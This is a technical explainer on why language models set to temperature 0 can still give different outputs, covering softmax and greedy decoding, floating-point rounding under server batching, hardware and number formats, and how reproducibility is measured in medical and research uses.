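# Output reproducibility and semantic consistency in language models, and why temperature 0 does not guarantee reliability

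## How a language model picks its words, and what temperature changes

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Most of these programs have a setting called temperature that controls how much chance affects each prediction. At a high temperature, the same question can get quite different replies. Setting the temperature to 0 removes this deliberate randomness, so people who build systems for hospitals, banks and laboratories often choose it, and some assume it guarantees a dependable system.

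*GPT-4o–Powered Preanesthetic AI* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Far Eastern Memorial Hospital in New Taipei City, Taiwan, that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to prepare for anaesthesia. Every midnight the system collects the records of patients scheduled for surgery the next day. For each patient it writes a report that grades physical health and rates the risk of nausea and vomiting after the operation as low, moderate or high. The team set the temperature to 0 "to support highly reproducible outputs" and tested the system on the records of 600 adults. Forty-nine of them had nausea or vomiting within a day of surgery, and the system had rated 27 of those 49 as low risk.

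Whether a report is dependable involves three separate questions: whether the system would write the same text if someone ran it again on the same record, whether a second report would have the same meaning, grade and rating even if the wording changed, and whether the rating is right. An administrator who saw "temperature 0" in the specification and concluded that the reports were dependable would be treating these as one question. The 27 low ratings could have been identical on every run and still have been wrong, because the patients were sick.

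A low rating from the system means that illness is unlikely, and only 4.8% of the patients with that rating fell ill, against 77.3% of those with a high one. But randomness seems to have had little to do with the system's limitations, and no temperature setting can make up for medical history missing from the input. When Lin and colleagues withheld data from Taiwan's national health insurance, with the temperature still at 0, the system's agreement with clinicians on the health grade fell from 0.883 to 0.518 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

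Lin and colleagues write that the setting does not guarantee strict determinism, and an anaesthesiologist had to check and sign every report. But Tarabanis, Khurshid and colleagues (2026), in *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models*, put 449 examination questions to 14 models and state that a temperature of zero "ensures deterministic and fully reproducible outputs". *System architecture and interactive LLM prompt framework*, which describes a prototype for obesity patients, gives "prevent clinical hallucination" among the reasons for choosing a temperature of 0.0. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. The prototype's outputs agreed completely over five runs on each of ten patient records. This is some evidence of repeatability on a small set, but no evidence about hallucination, because a model can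 repeat an invented finding in all five runs.

*LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) describes a bank that uses a model to assess credit and must show its regulator that identical customer profiles lead to identical decisions. Consistency matters here for its own sake, though it does not show that the decisions are good.

### From scores to probabilities

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. At every step, the model uses all the tokens so far to compute a raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the last stage of this computation as z = Wh + b, where h is a list of numbers that condenses the text so far, W is a matrix, b is a second list of numbers, and z holds the logits.

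Logits can be negative, and they add up to nothing in particular. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities, and the temperature T enters there:

`p_i = exp(z_i/T) / sum_j exp(z_j/T)`

To get each token's probability, the model divides the token's logit by T, raises e (about 2.718) to that power, and divides the result by the sum of the results for all tokens. The probabilities then add up to 1.

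Take an invented case in which the hospital's model is about to write its risk rating and only three tokens are in play. "Low" has a logit of 2.0, "moderate" 1.5 and "high" 0. At T = 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 4.48 and 1, which total 12.87, so "low" gets 7.39/12.87, or about 0.57. The same arithmetic at lower temperatures gives:

| Temperature | "low" (logit 2.0) | "moderate" (logit 1.5) | "high" (logit 0) |
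|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.993 | 0.007 | practically 0 |

The logits are the same in every row. Temperature leaves the model's scoring alone and changes only how sharply the probabilities favour the leader. The ratio of two probabilities makes this plain, since the total cancels out:

`p_i / p_j = exp((z_i - z_j)/T)`

The logit for "low" is 0.5 higher than the logit for "moderate". That makes "low" 1.65 times as probable as "moderate" at a temperature (T) of 1, 2.7 times at T = 0.5 and 148 times at T = 0.1. Changing the temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens by probability.

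A low temperature favors the top token less strongly when the two leading logits are close, though. If they were only 0.01 apart, T = 0.1 would still split the probability between them at about 52.5 to 47.5.

The small probabilities of less likely tokens also add up over a long text. If every step had the probabilities in the bottom row of the table, a 200-token reply would have about a 74% chance of containing at least one token that wasn't the most likely choice. Real text is less uniform, since one token is almost certain at many steps, but a temperature near 0 is still not equivalent to 0.

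How much the difference between temperatures 0.0 and 0.1 matters depends on whether one counts changes in wording or in conclusions. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* describes an experiment run at 0.1, which the researchers chose because several providers do not guarantee deterministic behaviour at 0.0. To check this choice, they gave 192 patient descriptions to eight model configurations at both settings. The diagnoses matched in 97.5% of the 1,536 pairs and differed in about 38. Some of those might also have differed between two runs at 0.0. The researchers compared diagnoses, so the result does not show how often the wording changed.

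### Choosing the token

Softmax gives each possible token a probability, and one token must then be chosen. The usual method is sampling, a random draw in which each token's chance equals its probability. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares this to throwing a dart at a line divided into pieces, one per token. Temperature changes the sizes of the pieces before the throw. Greedy decoding takes the largest piece instead of throwing the dart.

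Temperature 0 is meant to produce greedy decoding, but the formula cannot be used at T = 0 because z/0 is undefined. As T shrinks towards 0 from above, the leading token's probability approaches 1 and the others approach 0. (If two tokens tie exactly for the lead, each approaches one half, and the software needs a rule for breaking the tie.) Using a tiny temperature instead is not safe either, because at T = 0.001 a logit of 2 requires computing e to the power 2,000, far beyond the largest number that standard computer arithmetic can hold.

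Software therefore treats 0 as a special case. In the code of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, a temperature of 0 switches the program to greedy decoding, so it never divides by T. The program raises very small positive temperatures to a minimum value and gives a warning about numerical errors. A greedy request for several alternative replies to one prompt produces an error message, presumably because the replies would be identical.

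Some current models do not let developers set the temperature freely. For Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page states that temperature "must be 1.0 or unset". Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave temperature out of their requests. An argument for dependability that relies on temperature 0 therefore does not apply to these models.

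Two other common settings shorten the list of candidate tokens before a random draw. Top-k keeps only the k highest-scoring tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Top-p keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced it under the name nucleus sampling. In the example at T = 1, a top-p of 0.9 keeps "low" and "moderate", whose probabilities add up to 0.92, and drops "high". At T = 0.1 it keeps only "low". Unlike top-k, top-p keeps fewer tokens when the probabilities are more concentrated.

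Neither setting has any effect under greedy decoding, because the most probable token is never removed and remains the most probable. vLLM switches both off at temperature 0. Tarabanis and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and top-p to 0.9, choosing the top-p value to leave "room for creative expression". If the services they used treat 0 as greedy decoding, the top-p value had no effect on any answer.

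Computers make random draws with a pseudo-random generator, a procedure that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a long stream of numbers that look random. The same seed gives the same stream. Suppose the next number is 0.60. At T = 1, "low" occupies the line from 0 to 0.57 and "moderate" the stretch from there to 0.92, so the draw gives "moderate". At T = 0.5, "low" extends to 0.72, so the same draw gives "low". The seed determines only the number drawn. The lengths of the pieces depend on the logits and the temperature, and if those lengths change, the same seed can give a different token. Greedy decoding makes no random draw, so the seed has no effect on it.

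### One token feeds the next

Once the software has settled on a token, it adds the token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Holtzman and colleagues write the probability of a whole passage accordingly, as a product in which each token depends on all the earlier ones:

`P(x_1, ..., x_n) = P(x_1) × P(x_2 | x_1) × ... × P(x_n | x_1, ..., x_(n-1))`

The vertical bar means "given". Every token therefore becomes part of the input for everything after it.

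*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and", where the next word has a probability of 0.500 of being "eggs" and 0.499 of being "butter". Greedy decoding picks "eggs", but a shift of a thousandth would change the choice to "butter", and the model would then continue a different recipe.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports one such close call between two greedy answers to the same question. At the word where the answers diverged, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The risk is greatest for models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer, because an early difference can grow over thousands of tokens.

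The order of requests in a prompt also matters. Tarabanis and colleagues told their models to give the letter of the chosen answer first and then the explanation, so every token of the explanation depended on the letter the model had already generated. If two letters were almost equally probable and the model had picked the other one, it might well have written an equally fluent defence of that choice.

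This dependence also means that greedy decoding may not produce the text with the highest overall probability. Suppose token A has probability 0.6 and token B has 0.4, but the most probable continuation after A has probability 0.3, while the most probable one after B has 0.9. Greedy decoding picks A and ends with a pair whose probability is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, although the best pair starting with B has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The temperature-0 reply is therefore not necessarily the model's single best answer, because greedy decoding picks only the most probable next token at each step.

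The most probable text is not always good text. Using GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, Holtzman and colleagues found that methods that search for high-probability text tended to produce loops in open-ended writing, because each repetition of a phrase made the next more probable. Pure sampling drifted into incoherence instead, so they proposed top-p. The same feedback exists in any model that writes token by token, but GPT-2 is very weak by present standards, so its loops are little guide to how often a current model would repeat itself.

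### What temperature 0 guarantees

Joshi and colleagues separate intentional randomness, which designers add by sampling, from implementation randomness, which comes from the hardware and software. Temperature 0 removes the intentional randomness. On a computer with infinitely precise arithmetic, the same prompt would then always produce the same text. Real computers round numbers, and the rounding can differ between runs, so the logits can differ slightly.

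Consistency at temperature 0 varies a good deal between models. At that setting, Khatchadourian and Franco got identical text in all 16 runs per task from two small models, while a much larger one, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 12.5% for consistency. Temperature 0 guarantees only that, given identical logits, the software makes no deliberate random choice among the tokens.

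## Output reproducibility: what counts as the same output from the same input

Output reproducibility means getting the same text again from the same prompt, model and settings. The hospital system in New Taipei City would have it if two runs on one patient's record produced the same report. Whether two reports count as the same depends on whether the comparison covers every character or only the risk rating. Whether the two runs had the same input can also be disputed, since the provider might have changed the model or the hardware in between.

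### How much of the output has to match

The strictest comparison requires every logit the model computes to agree between runs to the last binary digit. A weaker one requires only identical text. If "low" has a logit of 2.0000 in one run and 2.0001 in the next, and "moderate" stays at 1.5, greedy decoding picks "low" both times, so the text is the same even though the logits differ.

A still weaker standard requires only that the extracted answers match. A program pulls the rating, or the letter of a multiple-choice option, out of each reply and ignores the rest. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment in which language models took a graduate economics exam, the author sent one question twice to R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with the temperature set to zero. Both final answers had the same correct value, but the derivations differed token by token.

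*Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026) shows how much measured reproducibility depends on the level at which outputs are compared. Suzuki used models to check public documents about blood glucose meters against regulatory guidance. For each requirement, a model gave a label (such as "Satisfied"), a reason and quotations as evidence. Suzuki sent each of 70 prompts five times a day on two days to 14 commercial deployments, each a model accessed through a particular service. On the first day, Claude Opus 5.5, accessed through Anthropic's own service, changed its label on 11 of the 70 prompts, the passages it cited on 23, the exact quotations on 37 and the full output on all 70. The share of prompts that changed was therefore 16%, 33%, 53% or 100%, depending on the level of comparison.

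One of those prompts asked whether a study had used at least two meters, with at least ten measurements per glucose level on each. One run cited a study with ten meters and answered "Satisfied". Another cited a different study in the same document and answered "Not satisfied", and the remaining three answered "Cannot determine". An expert who must sign the assessment needs both the label and the evidence to stay the same across runs.

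It is also possible to compare many runs with many other runs. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, propose this for researchers who use language models to label political texts. They treat each run as one draw from a distribution, and count a replication as successful if it recovers the same distribution of results. Suppose the hospital system rated a patient low in 70 of 100 runs this week and in 69 of 100 next week. The distribution would look the same, even though many individual runs disagreed. (A finite number of runs can't prove that two distributions are identical. It can only fail to find a difference.)

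A steady overall score can hide changes in individual cases. Two runs could each label 80 of 100 texts correctly and get a different 20 wrong. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026), a study of finding patients' identifying details in medical notes, one configuration of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had a precision (the share of flagged passages that were identifying details) of 0.844 over five trials, varying by about 0.003. The number of false alarms still ranged from 310 to 329, so the outputs can't all have been the same. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn that a few changed labels on influential observations can shift a study's statistical results, and recommend checking how those results vary between runs.

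Joshi and colleagues sort these possibilities into three levels:

- Bitwise determinism: the whole output, and implicitly every number computed on the way to it, is identical on each run. This needs decoding without random choices, arithmetic in a fixed order, and the same hardware and software.
- Distributional reproducibility: single outputs may differ, but the frequencies of the different outcomes stay the same.
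- Semantic stability: the meaning or the task outcome stays the same when someone repeats the request or changes it slightly.

Joshi and colleagues order these levels from strictest to weakest, but the second, a stable output distribution, doesn't guarantee the third, semantic stability. A system that consistently rates a patient low in 70% of runs and moderate in 30% has a perfectly stable distribution, yet two of its runs will contradict each other 42% of the time. The scheme has no separate levels for identical text and identical extracted answers. Identical text is a slightly weaker requirement than bitwise determinism, and an identical answer is one simple kind of semantic stability.

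### Total agreement over N runs

*Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) introduced two measures of agreement, both calculated by sending each question in a set N times. TARr@N, the total agreement rate for raw output, is the percentage of questions for which all N replies are identical strings. TARa@N, the total agreement rate for answers, is the percentage for which the answers extracted from all N replies are the same. Neither measures whether the answers are correct.

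Here is an invented example with five patients and three runs:

| Patient | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Same text? | Same rating? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low risk. | Low risk. | Low risk. | yes | yes |
| B | Moderate risk. | Risk: moderate. | Moderate risk. | no | yes |
| C | High risk. | High risk. | The risk is high. | no | yes |
| D | Low risk. | Low risk | Low risk. | no | yes |
| E | Low risk. | Low risk. | Moderate risk. | no | no |

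TARr@3 is 20% (1 in 5) and TARa@3 is 80% (4 in 5). Patient D fails TARr@3 because of a missing full stop. Only patient E's result would matter to an anaesthetist, but a program that expected the exact words "Low risk." could fail on D as well.

Both measures depend on N, and adding runs can only lower them. Suppose a model gives its usual answer to each question with probability 0.95 and one particular alternative otherwise. Two runs agree on about 90% of questions, while ten runs all agree on only about 60%. Suzuki also reports the probability that two runs of one prompt differ, which doesn't depend on the number of runs. For the labels from Claude Opus 5.5 this was 8%, half the 16% of prompts that changed at least once in five runs. Either figure could be called a flip rate, so a reported flip rate is hard to interpret unless its author states which one it is.

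### What Atil and colleagues found

Atil and colleagues first published their study in August 2024 and revised it in April 2025, and its models are now old. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3 and Mixtral-8x7B on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, of 100 to 282 questions each, on subjects such as college mathematics, European history and humorous misspellings of film titles. They set the temperature to 0, fixed the seed and ran each model on every set ten times with worked examples in the prompt and ten times without.

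These are some of the results with examples in the prompt, all in percent:

| Model and task | Median accuracy | TARr@10 | TARa@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, navigation | 98.8 | 46.0 | 99.6 |
| GPT-4o, misspelt names | 90.8 | 0.0 | 95.2 |
| GPT-4o, college mathematics | 69.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, college mathematics | 38.0 | 76.0 | 89.0 |
| Llama-3-70B, professional accounting | 67.2 | 0.0 | 69.5 |
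| Mixtral-8x7B, college mathematics | 31.5 | 0.0 | 7.0 |

On the misspelt names, GPT-4o never produced identical text in all ten runs of a question, but it gave the same answer in all ten runs for 95.2% of the questions. Its answers were much less stable on college mathematics. On those questions, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo repeated itself far more often than GPT-4o but was right far less often.

Atil and colleagues found that, on some tasks, a model's accuracy was up to 15 percentage points higher in its best run than in its worst. They also report a gap of about 70 points between best and worst possible performance, which they calculated by combining the results of ten runs. The best case counts a question as correct if the model got it right in any run, and the worst case counts it as wrong if the model got it wrong in any run. For Mixtral on college mathematics, these scores were 75% and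 3%. The gap between them is the share of questions the model answered correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others, and it doesn't mean that any single run scored 3%.

Longer replies were associated with less agreement in both text and answers. This is consistent with one changed token altering everything after it, but it is only a correlation, and harder questions may also lead to longer replies. Atil and colleagues acknowledge that the extraction program had many hand-written rules, so a different program might change some TARa values.

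In Suzuki's more recent measurements, from October 2026, none of the 14 deployments returned the same output every time for every prompt, and 12 changed at least one label over the two days. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Atil and colleagues, because most current models no longer let the user choose greedy decoding. Eight of the deployments rejected temperature 0 and ran at their default settings, and the four from Google accepted the value but ignored it. Only the two deployments of Claude Haiku 4.5, each through a different service, ran at temperature 0.

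### What belongs to the input

Joshi and colleagues treat the user's prompt as the input, because users expect identical replies to identical prompts whatever else the server is doing. They also describe an alternative, in which the input is the whole batch of requests on the server. By that definition, a server could be fully deterministic while each user got varying replies to the same prompt, because other people's requests can affect the arithmetic.

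Users rarely see some of the things that can change between two runs of the same prompt. A chat product may put hidden instructions before the user's words, and if those instructions include today's date, the model receives a different prompt tomorrow. The provider may also replace the model without changing its name. OpenAI has offered a "system fingerprint", a code that helps developers notice changes in the system behind its models, but Joshi and colleagues note that this offers only "mostly consistent" output.

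A log may record a setting, such as temperature 0, that the model did not use. OpenAI's reasoning models return an error if a request includes a temperature. *Wrong and More Confident* reports that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, accepted the same request without an error, but the temperature had no effect. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* reports that the interface it used for Amazon's Bedrock service offers no way to set a seed.

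Reproducibility also depends on the service used to reach the model. Claude Haiku 4.5's full output varied within a day on 31 of Suzuki's 70 prompts through Anthropic's own service, but on only 2 through Bedrock with the same version and settings. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same labels in all five runs on each day, but one or two labels changed between the days, depending on the service. A test confined to one day would have missed these changes. Cache state (whether the server reuses stored work from an earlier request) was associated with variation through only one of the services.

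Suzuki also built a system that ran an open model, Gemma 4 31B, on hardware under the company's control. It reproduced all 776 of its assessments byte for byte after restarts, on a later day and on another machine with the same model of graphics chip. Then Suzuki moved it to a different chip, Nvidia's H100. Among the 650 assessments whose prompts were still identical, 30 labels changed. A second H100 machine reproduced the first one's results exactly. The system was fully reproducible if the chip model counts as part of the input, and otherwise it wasn't. (Suzuki's employer sells the system, and nobody outside the company has yet repeated the test.)

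### Repeatability, reproducibility and a muddle of terms

Measurement science has long had separate terms for repeating a measurement under the same conditions and under changed ones. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2012), which the International Bureau of Weights and Measures publishes for a joint committee of standards bodies, defines both. A *repeatability condition of measurement* requires the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location, with repeated measurements over a short period. A *reproducibility condition* involves different locations, operators and measuring systems. According to the vocabulary, a specification should state which conditions changed and which did not, as far as is practical.

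By these definitions, sending one prompt ten times in an hour tests repeatability, and sending it again next month through another service tests reproducibility. Computing researchers often call both reproducibility. The Association for Computing Machinery's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the professional society's definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" to match usage in other sciences, so the label on a paper from early 2020 can mean the opposite of the same label a year later.

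Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, quote the new definitions but use the two words interchangeably because their own work fitted neither definition. They tried to repeat 18 software engineering studies that had used OpenAI's models. Thirteen had incomplete or unusable materials. Of the other five, none could be fully reproduced, and two seemed to be partly reproducible. Most of these failures were unrelated to randomness in a model.

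Two studies add further meanings of reproducibility. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) examines repeated data analyses by language models. In *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026) asked two models 15 questions about bird flu, each in its original wording and five others, and repeated each wording 30 times.

| Source | Word | What stays the same | What changes |
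|---|---|---|---|
| JCGM | reproducibility | the same or similar object | place, operators, measuring system |
| ACM, since 2020 | reproduced | the original materials | the team |
| ACM, since 2020 | replicated | the result sought | the team and the materials |
| Timoneda and Vallejo Vera | replicability | data, code and model | nothing |
| Timoneda and Vallejo Vera | reproducibility | the model | the data |
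| *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* | reproducibility | the prompt | nothing |
| Dalla Pria and colleagues | repeatability | the prompt | nothing |
| Dalla Pria and colleagues | reproducibility | the underlying question | the wording |

Dalla Pria and colleagues compared the meaning of answers rather than their text, at a temperature of 1.0, so neither of their scores measures output reproducibility. They found that GPT-5's reproducibility was higher than its repeatability, which would be strange for a measuring instrument. The likely reason is that their repeatability score compares single answers, whereas their reproducibility score compares averages of 30 answers, and averaging removes much of the variation between runs.

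### What exact repetition is good for

Joshi and colleagues argue against making determinism the default aim for language models, but they call it extremely valuable for debugging, regression testing and some scientific audits. For example, if the hospital system once wrote a report that mixed up two drugs, an engineer debugging it needs to reproduce the error to find the cause. If a second run produces a correct report, the engineer can't tell whether the fault is gone or just rare.

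A regression test checks whether a change to a system has broken something that used to work. Suppose the hospital edits its prompt, reruns 600 old records and finds 12 new ratings. If the unedited system also changes about 12 ratings each time it runs, the test shows very little, and the hospital would need many repeated runs to separate the effect of the edit from ordinary variation. If the system repeats its outputs exactly, a single rerun is enough to attribute all 12 changes to the edit, though they may not be important. In Suzuki's test, changing the chip changed 30 labels, although no one had altered the model or the question.

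In an audit or incident replay, exact repetition shows that the recorded system produces the stored report from the recorded documents. It also lets the auditor see the prompt and evidence as they were at the time. This works only if someone kept the system, the prompt and the documents. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) describes an archive that includes model versions, observation times, sampling settings and random seeds. Even so, the paper limits exact reproduction to the archived outputs and treats any new ones as statistical replications, because the model may change after publication.

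European rules require manufacturers to keep technical documentation on medical devices for at least 10 years, or 15 for implants, but providers retire hosted models at a few months' notice. So the stored output will often be the only thing left to inspect long before the retention period ends. It can show what the expert saw, but not whether the system would have produced the same output again.

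## Why the same prompt at temperature 0 can return different text

If the hospital in New Taipei City runs yesterday's record through the same model again, with the same prompt and the temperature still at 0, the second report can differ from the first. Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest logit, but the logits come from a very long calculation, which the server may carry out slightly differently each time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, written by Horace He for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, traces the causes step by step.

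### Adding the same numbers in a different order

A computer stores each number to a limited number of digits and rounds off the rest. A machine that keeps three digits, for example, would add 1,230 and 23.4 and store 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. Because the computer rounds after every addition, the order of the additions can affect the total. In typical computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0 because rounding removes the 0.1 in the first step, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab added eight numbers whose exact sum is zero in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

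Many servers run language models in BF16, a 16-bit format with coarse steps between numbers. Yuan and colleagues give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The next number after 1 that BF16 can hold is about 1.0078. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half a step, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it starts from 1 and adds the small numbers one at a time, each sum rounds back to 1. The 32-bit format FP32 has steps 65,536 times smaller and gives the same total in both orders.

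A logit is a sum of this kind, with one term for each number in the list that summarizes the text so far. A typical model has thousands of numbers in this list, and its earlier stages compute many similar sums to produce them.

### How server load changes the order

A server with many users groups their requests into a batch and runs the model on the whole batch at once, so the batch size varies with traffic. The model runs on graphics chips (GPUs), where small programs called kernels divide the work among each chip's many cores.

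Batch size can affect the order in which a kernel adds numbers. In a large batch, there are enough sums to occupy every core, so each core can compute a sum of, say, 1,000 products from start to finish. In a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the kernel may split the sum into four parts of 250, give each part to a different core and add the four subtotals. This is faster, but the different order of additions can change the last digits of the total. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied two large matrices and compared the first row of the result with the same row computed on its own. The two versions differed by as much as 1,669, in sums whose individual terms ran to about a million.

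The software that runs the model, often called the engine, also chooses among several kernels. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows that this choice depends partly on the number of tokens in the batch, and that two kernels computing the same sum can round it differently. In one case, two settings of the same kernel gave different values for 31 of 32 probabilities, while in another, 18 settings gave results identical to the last bit. Nothing in the source code distinguished the two cases, so the only way to tell them apart was to run the kernels.

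Rounding contributes to the variation, but the unpredictable order in which a GPU's cores finish their work does not, at least with the kernels in common use. Explanations often cite both. Yuan and colleagues, for example, describe the order of additions as "determined by thread scheduling", a thread being one strand of parallel work. The finishing order can affect a total when cores add their results to it as they finish, an operation known as an atomic add. But Thinking Machines Lab points out that running a language model normally involves no atomic adds. When the lab multiplied the same two grids of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU, it got exactly the same result every time, although the chip was using rounded numbers and many cores at once. Yuan and colleagues' measurements don't depend on this point, because their experiment varied batch sizes and hardware.

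A server can therefore be deterministic while its users see variation. It would repeat its outputs exactly if it received the same requests grouped in the same way, but each user controls only one of those requests. The same applies to servers that use other kinds of chip, because they also batch requests.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports results that fit this explanation. Repeated runs on the same inputs matched bit for bit when the chip model, software versions, number format and division of work between chips were fixed. Adding other requests to the batch generally changed the numbers computed for the original request. However, batch size had no effect on the prompt-processing stage when the prompt was longer than 4,000 tokens, probably because a prompt that long fully occupies the chip by itself.

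Normally, only the number and size of the other requests affect the output, not their content. Xin and colleagues mention one exception. Some servers save time by converting intermediate values to an 8-bit format, using a single scale for the whole batch. Another user's text can then change that scale, which directly affects the rounding for every request in the batch.

### From a small shift to a different text

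Most of these shifts change nothing, because the leading token is far enough ahead. *RebaseKV* (2026), a paper on speeding up systems in which several models work together, gives a condition under which greedy decoding is certain to pick the same token:

`largest change in any logit < (top logit − second logit) / 2`

If every logit shifts by less than half the gap between the top two, the top token stays the same. Even if the highest logit falls and the second-highest rises, they can't close the gap. In the earlier example, "low" had a logit of 2.0 and "moderate" had 1.5, so "low" remains the top token as long as every logit shifts by less than 0.25. If "moderate" had 1.99 instead, this would be guaranteed only for shifts below 0.005. A larger shift doesn't always change the token, because two logits that rise by the same amount keep their order.

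In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, a small change in logits switched the top token from "know" to "have". The gap between two tokens' logits can be calculated from the ratio of their probabilities. "Know" led by about 0.125 in the first run and "have" led by about 0.0002 in the second, so the gap changed by about 0.125. Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are also 0.125 apart, so if both logits lay in that range, one rounding step would have been enough to cause the change.

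Thinking Machines Lab tested how often such flips occur on a working server. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature 0 and let each reply run to 1,000 tokens. The replies included 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

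This first split explains only a small part of the variety. The 8 "New York City" replies can account for at most 8 of the 80 versions, so the other 992 replies must have split into at least 72 versions later. The test used one prompt on one model, and a different prompt could produce many more versions or only one.

Even when flips are rare, long texts will often differ. If each token had a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping, about 40% of 512-token replies and almost every 10,000-token chain of reasoning would contain at least one flip.

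*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared 512-token replies from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The same 350 requests were sent first one at a time and then at six per second, so that the server batched them. The replies usually matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, and some matched to the end. Once they diverged, most had hardly any further stretch of matching tokens.

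Xin and colleagues varied only the load on the server. They gave 1,319 school mathematics problems to two models through SGLang, a widely used open-source engine, first with 8 requests in progress at a time, then with 64, then with all of them at once:

| Model | Problems with changed text | Problems with a changed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 790 (60%) | 33 (2.5%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 484 (37%) | 16 (1.2%) |

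These changes occurred across three runs, so they would probably be more frequent across ten. Qwen's overall accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%.

### Number formats and hardware

Yuan and colleagues measured how much hardware and number format affect the output of greedy decoding. They ran four models under 12 configurations, which varied the GPU type (two types), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32). They tested each configuration in BF16, FP16 (another 16-bit format, with steps eight times finer) and FP32.

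The least stable result came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, on the 30 problems of AIME'24, an American mathematics contest. Across the 12 configurations, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in BF16, 5.74 in FP16 and 0 in FP32. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so 9.15 points is between two and three problems. A difference of that size between two models could easily look like progress. The length of the replies varied even more, with an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens per problem in BF16 and 0 in FP32.

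On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only about 1 point in BF16, although its text diverged on more than 90% of the problems, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Two models that don't write long chains of reasoning had steadier accuracy on AIME'24, with standard deviations below 2 points in BF16. All four models are old and have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the figures are a poor guide to how much a current large model would vary.

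The order of the additions can still vary in FP32, but the resulting shifts are so small that they rarely overturn even a close decision. However, FP32 doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16, which Yuan and colleagues consider impractical for many services. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) in BF16 and converts them to FP32 one set at a time, just before each calculation. LayerCast used 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of the MATH500 replies diverged.

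Splitting a model across four GPUs instead of two changes how the chips add up their partial results, and Yuan and colleagues generally saw larger shifts with four. Such configurations matter to users as well as researchers, because customers of a hosted service can't choose them and usually can't tell when the provider changes them.

### Work left over from earlier requests

Output can vary even when a person runs a model alone on a private computer, with no requests from other users. One possible cause is prefix caching. As a model reads a prompt, it computes intermediate numbers for each token, called keys and values, and the engine can reuse them if the next prompt begins with the same text. This saves the most time for agents, which are programs that let a model work through a task in many steps and send it the whole history at each step. According to SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington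 project, about 96% of the prompt tokens in recorded sessions of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex came from such a cache.

Reusing stored keys and values is mathematically equivalent to recomputing them, but the rounding can differ. The engine first computes the keys and values for the model's earlier output one token at a time, as it generates the text. If it recomputes them later, it processes the tokens in large groups, often with a different kernel.

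*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested 80 agent tasks at temperature 0, with a fixed seed and one request at a time. Ten configurations of engine, model and number format each ran all the tasks twice without prefix caching. The second run matched the first in all 800 cases, including the probability of every token.

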